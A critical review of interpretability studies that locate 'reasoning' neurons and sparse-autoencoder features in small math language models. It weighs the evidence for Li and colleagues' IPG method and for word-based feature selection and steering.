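IPG adds an average along a path and a weight for the outcome to a plain gradient. Li and colleagues test the path average by comparing IPG with the raw policy gradient, which uses only the gradient at the actual activations. To test the outcome weight, they compare IPG with three methods that explain stored texts: integrated gradients (IG); Neuron Shapley, which applies the Shapley value to neurons; and AttnLRP, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation for transformers.

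| Method for choosing neurons | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME (of 30) | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw policy gradient | not reported | 64.6% | 5 | not reported |
| IG | 82.9% | 64.4% | 4 | 29.3% |
| Neuron Shapley | 83.5% | 64.8% | 4 | 30.3% |
| AttnLRP | 83.6% | 64.0% | 5 | 28.3% |
| IPG | 84.6% | 65.8% | 6 | 33.3% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the gains depend critically on integration. Their evidence is a difference of six questions on MATH-500 and one on AIME, or eight and one when they select features instead of neurons. These differences are too small to support the conclusion, and the comparison omits GSM8K, the largest test set. One would also expect a small difference if the program reused the same answers along the whole path.

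The comparison with the other three methods changes several things at once. For those methods, Li and colleagues sampled texts, held their tokens fixed and explained the total log-probability of the answer tokens. This target differs from IPG's, and it gives no credit for the token route when the answer tokens exclude the reasoning. The other methods also don't use scores from a reward model. When IPG uses right-or-wrong scores, its 64.2% on MATH-500 falls within the range of the other three and its 26.8% on GPQA is below all three, although these figures may come from different layers.

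A more direct test would be to multiply each text's IG scores by the advantage before adding them up. If that closed the gap, the outcome weight would explain it. The raw policy gradient has an outcome weight, but its result on MATH-500 was within three questions of all three fixed-text methods.

IPG also beat ReFT, which trains a small change to the model's activations. But ReFT lowered GSM8K accuracy from 82.4% to 62.5% in the experiment, so this comparison is little evidence that IPG works well.

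### Agreement with group ablation

Li and colleagues tested more directly whether IPG finds the neurons whose removal changes the outcome. They drew random groups of neurons, set each group to zero in one layer while the model wrote new answers, and kept the groups that lowered accuracy most. They then counted how many of these reference neurons each method placed in its top 5%, using part of MATH-500 and five random seeds.

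| Method | Qwen2.5-Math | Distilled DeepSeek model |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.064 | 0.064 |
| IG | 0.091 | 0.066 |
| Neuron Shapley | 0.072 | 0.065 |
| AttnLRP | 0.082 | 0.062 |
| IPG | 0.305 | 0.246 |

In Qwen2.5-Math, the top 5% is about 77 coordinates. IPG shares about 23 of them with the reference, IG about seven and a random choice about five. The DeepSeek result is especially interesting because that model's answers average about 4,000 tokens, compared with 550 for Qwen. The agreement with the reference is the paper's best evidence that the ranking contains information about outcomes, because the reference comes from regenerated answers and involves no gradients. Large activations alone can't explain the agreement, because IG scores also contain the activation as a factor.

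The test favours IPG because the reference uses correctness as its outcome and zero as its replacement value. Both choices suit a method that aims to estimate effects on correctness. The other methods' low overlap therefore doesn't show that they explain their own target badly. The comparison also omits the raw policy gradient and the most active neurons, both obvious candidates for a high overlap.

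The score of 0.305 is also hard to judge. A neuron that is harmless to remove can enter the reference set because it shared a group with one that is harmful to remove, so even a perfect ranking would score below 1. Comparing two reference sets built from different random groups would give a realistic ceiling. The overlap for Qwen also varied a lot (standard deviation 0.113).

### Transfer to other tasks and another model

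If the selected neurons support reasoning in general, they should also help on problems that weren't used to select them. Amplifying neurons selected on MATH-500 raised GSM8K accuracy to 84.1%, close to the main result. It also raised the number of tasks solved on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks, from 19 (11.6%) to 35 (21.3%). With the best rival method, the model solved 25. Even if the amplified model failed every task it had solved before and solved 35 others, a gain this large would arise by chance only about 3% of the time. This is the most impressive gain on any single test, although the choice of settings may have inflated it, and a mathematics model may do better on programming tasks just by changing the format of its output.

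Neurons selected on HumanEval raised accuracy on CSQA, a commonsense test with five options per question, from 21.1% to 22.7%. Random guessing would score 20%, so this is weak evidence about reasoning.

The lists of neurons from different test sets are similar. Li and colleagues measure this with the Dice coefficient, the share of neurons in common when two lists have equal length. It ranges from 0.50 to 0.69 for IPG and from 0.08 to 0.14 for random lists. The lowest IPG value, for GSM8K and GPQA, is still surprisingly high given that the model is near chance on GPQA. Some of the similarity may therefore come from something other than correctness, such as the reward model's general preferences or a few coordinates with large activations everywhere. Shuffling the marks among the answers and recomputing the scores would test this. If the shuffled lists were still similar to one another, their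 similarity would not depend on the outcome.

Li and colleagues also amplified the neurons in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B that had the same coordinates as those they had found in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct. The two models are related, and the distilled one learned from the reasoning of the much larger DeepSeek-R1.

| | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 75.2% | 60.6% | 5 of 30 | 4 of 30 |
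| With transferred neurons amplified | 78.0% | 63.8% | 9 of 30 | 9 of 30 |

These gains are larger than those in the model the neurons came from. The paper concludes that distillation preserves and amplifies the original mechanisms. The table shows only that amplifying these coordinates helps the second model. It has no row for random or highly active coordinates, which did as well or nearly as well as IPG's on AIME in the original model.

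### Features chosen by reasoning words

Other researchers look for reasoning features by the words they are active near. Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, compared DeepSeek-R1's reasoning with reference solutions to the same problems and chose ten words typical of R1's reasoning, such as "wait" and "maybe". They then scored each of 65,536 dictionary features in a smaller DeepSeek model. The score is the feature's share of all feature activation near these words, from two tokens before to three tokens after, minus its share everywhere else.

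The first share also shrinks if a feature responds more strongly to some of the ten words than to others. For example, a feature with 0.5% of the activation near the words and 0.1% elsewhere scores 0.4 percentage points if it responds to all ten equally. The score drops to about 0.2 if the entropy of its responses, a measure of their evenness, is half the maximum.

They inspected the 200 features with the highest scores and kept 46 that seemed to express uncertainty, exploration or reflection. They then tested each one by adding its direction to the activations at twice the feature's maximum strength. On MATH-500, nine of the 46 raised accuracy by at least half a point, 29 had little effect or lowered it by up to two points, and eight lowered it by up to four points.

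Galichin and colleagues retested the nine best features and one that shortened the answers, using a majority vote over four answers. Six features improved the scores on all three tests. MATH-500 scores rose from 93.2% to between 94.0% and 95.4%, but the researchers had chosen the features using that test. On AIME and GPQA, which are fairer tests, the number of correct AIME answers rose from 16 to between 17 and 20, and GPQA scores rose from 50% to between 51% and 54%. The six improvements aren't independent, because all six are measured against the same results from the unaltered model. If those results were low by chance, every feature would look good.

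Most of the six features made the model write more, but the one with the highest AIME score slightly shortened the model's answers, so longer reasoning can't be the whole explanation.

None of the 46 features appeared in a dictionary for the base model, and only 4% appeared after that dictionary was trained further on reasoning text. With both the reasoning model and reasoning text, 51% to 60% appeared. Galichin and colleagues take this as evidence that the features are part of the ability to reason. But a feature for the habit of writing "wait" would show the same pattern, because the fine-tuning also teaches that habit.

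The finding also affects the comparison with IPG. Li and colleagues trained their dictionary for Qwen2.5-Math, a model without R1-style training, on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. That is close to the combination in which only 4% of the features appeared. In their tests, amplifying the features chosen by reasoning words raised GSM8K accuracy to 83.3%, and suppressing them left it at 82.3%. This model may have had few reasoning features for the method to find.

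Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, select features by their effect on the output instead of their activity. They first keep only features that raise the logits of words typical of a strategy such as backtracking, which eliminates over 99% of the dictionary. They then rank the remaining features by how well they control the strategy. Steering with the selected features to redirect models from wrong paths raised accuracy by seven percentage points. The first step scores only the effect on the next token, so it would miss a feature that influences the strategy only through later text.

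### Tests for a genuine reasoning feature

Ma and colleagues propose three conditions for calling a feature a reasoning feature. It must be much more active on reasoning than on other text, stay inactive on other text that borrows phrases from reasoning, and stay active on paraphrased reasoning. Inserting a few tokens activated many candidates, as described earlier. For 248 of the remaining features, Gemini 3 Pro guessed what each one detects and wrote counterexamples in up to ten rounds. Text without reasoning counted as a counterexample if it raised the feature's activation above half its maximum on reasoning text, and a paraphrase of reasoning counted if the activation stayed below a twentieth of that maximum.

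None of the 248 features passed. The test is strict because a capable adversary gets many attempts at each feature, and it would help to know how often features with an undisputed meaning pass it. But the sample includes 40 features from the dictionary that Galichin and colleagues trained, so the result weakens the case for labelling such features by the text that activates them.

Ma and colleagues also suggest why sparse dictionaries might favour words over reasoning. Suppose an activation vector contains a cue of size 1 in a single direction, such as the presence of "wait", and variation of total size 1 spread randomly over 100 other directions, so that the variation in each direction is typically 0.1. A sparsity penalty that shrinks every coordinate by 0.2, and sets those smaller than 0.2 to zero, keeps 0.8 of the cue, or 64% of its squared length, but only about 1% of the squared length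 of the variation. They present this deliberately simple model as motivation, not as a full account of how dictionaries learn.

In a small steering test, Ma and colleagues added three features with large activation differences at twice their maximum strength, as Galichin and colleagues did. AIME accuracy fell from 26.7% to 20.0% and 10.0% for two of the features and didn't change for the third. GPQA accuracy fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. Two of these GPQA results are below chance, so the intervention probably damaged the model's ability to give a usable answer. Ma and colleagues don't regard steering as a reliable test, because making a model write "wait" more often can change its accuracy even if the feature represents only the word.

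Ma and colleagues list IPG, in an appendix, among the studies that compare activations on reasoning text with those on other text, but IPG doesn't select units that way, and they didn't test its features. A feature that fails their tests could still have a large effect on the outcome, because writing "therefore" at the right moment may help a model finish a solution. They also limit their conclusions to single features with a single meaning, which leaves open whether reasoning is spread over many units, such as the groups of neurons IPG selects.

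Ma and colleagues' tests are relevant to how Li and colleagues interpret IPG's features. Feature 486, which they interpret as a planning feature, is most active on the words "first step", and feature 12179, which they link to summarising, is most active on "Therefore". Ma and colleagues found that openers such as "Let's break down" are among the most common false signs of reasoning. One could test whether feature 486 responds to planning or to the wording that usually accompanies it by inserting "Let's start with the first step" into a recipe and rewriting a plan without such phrases.

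To test how such a feature affects the answer, one could raise the probability of "first step" and similar phrases directly, by as much as amplifying the feature does, and compare the gains in accuracy. If the gains were equal, the feature would probably help only by making the model write those words. If amplifying the feature helped more, it would have to do something else as well.

Nobody appears to have published an independent replication of IPG by early December 2026, and the lack of released code makes one harder.
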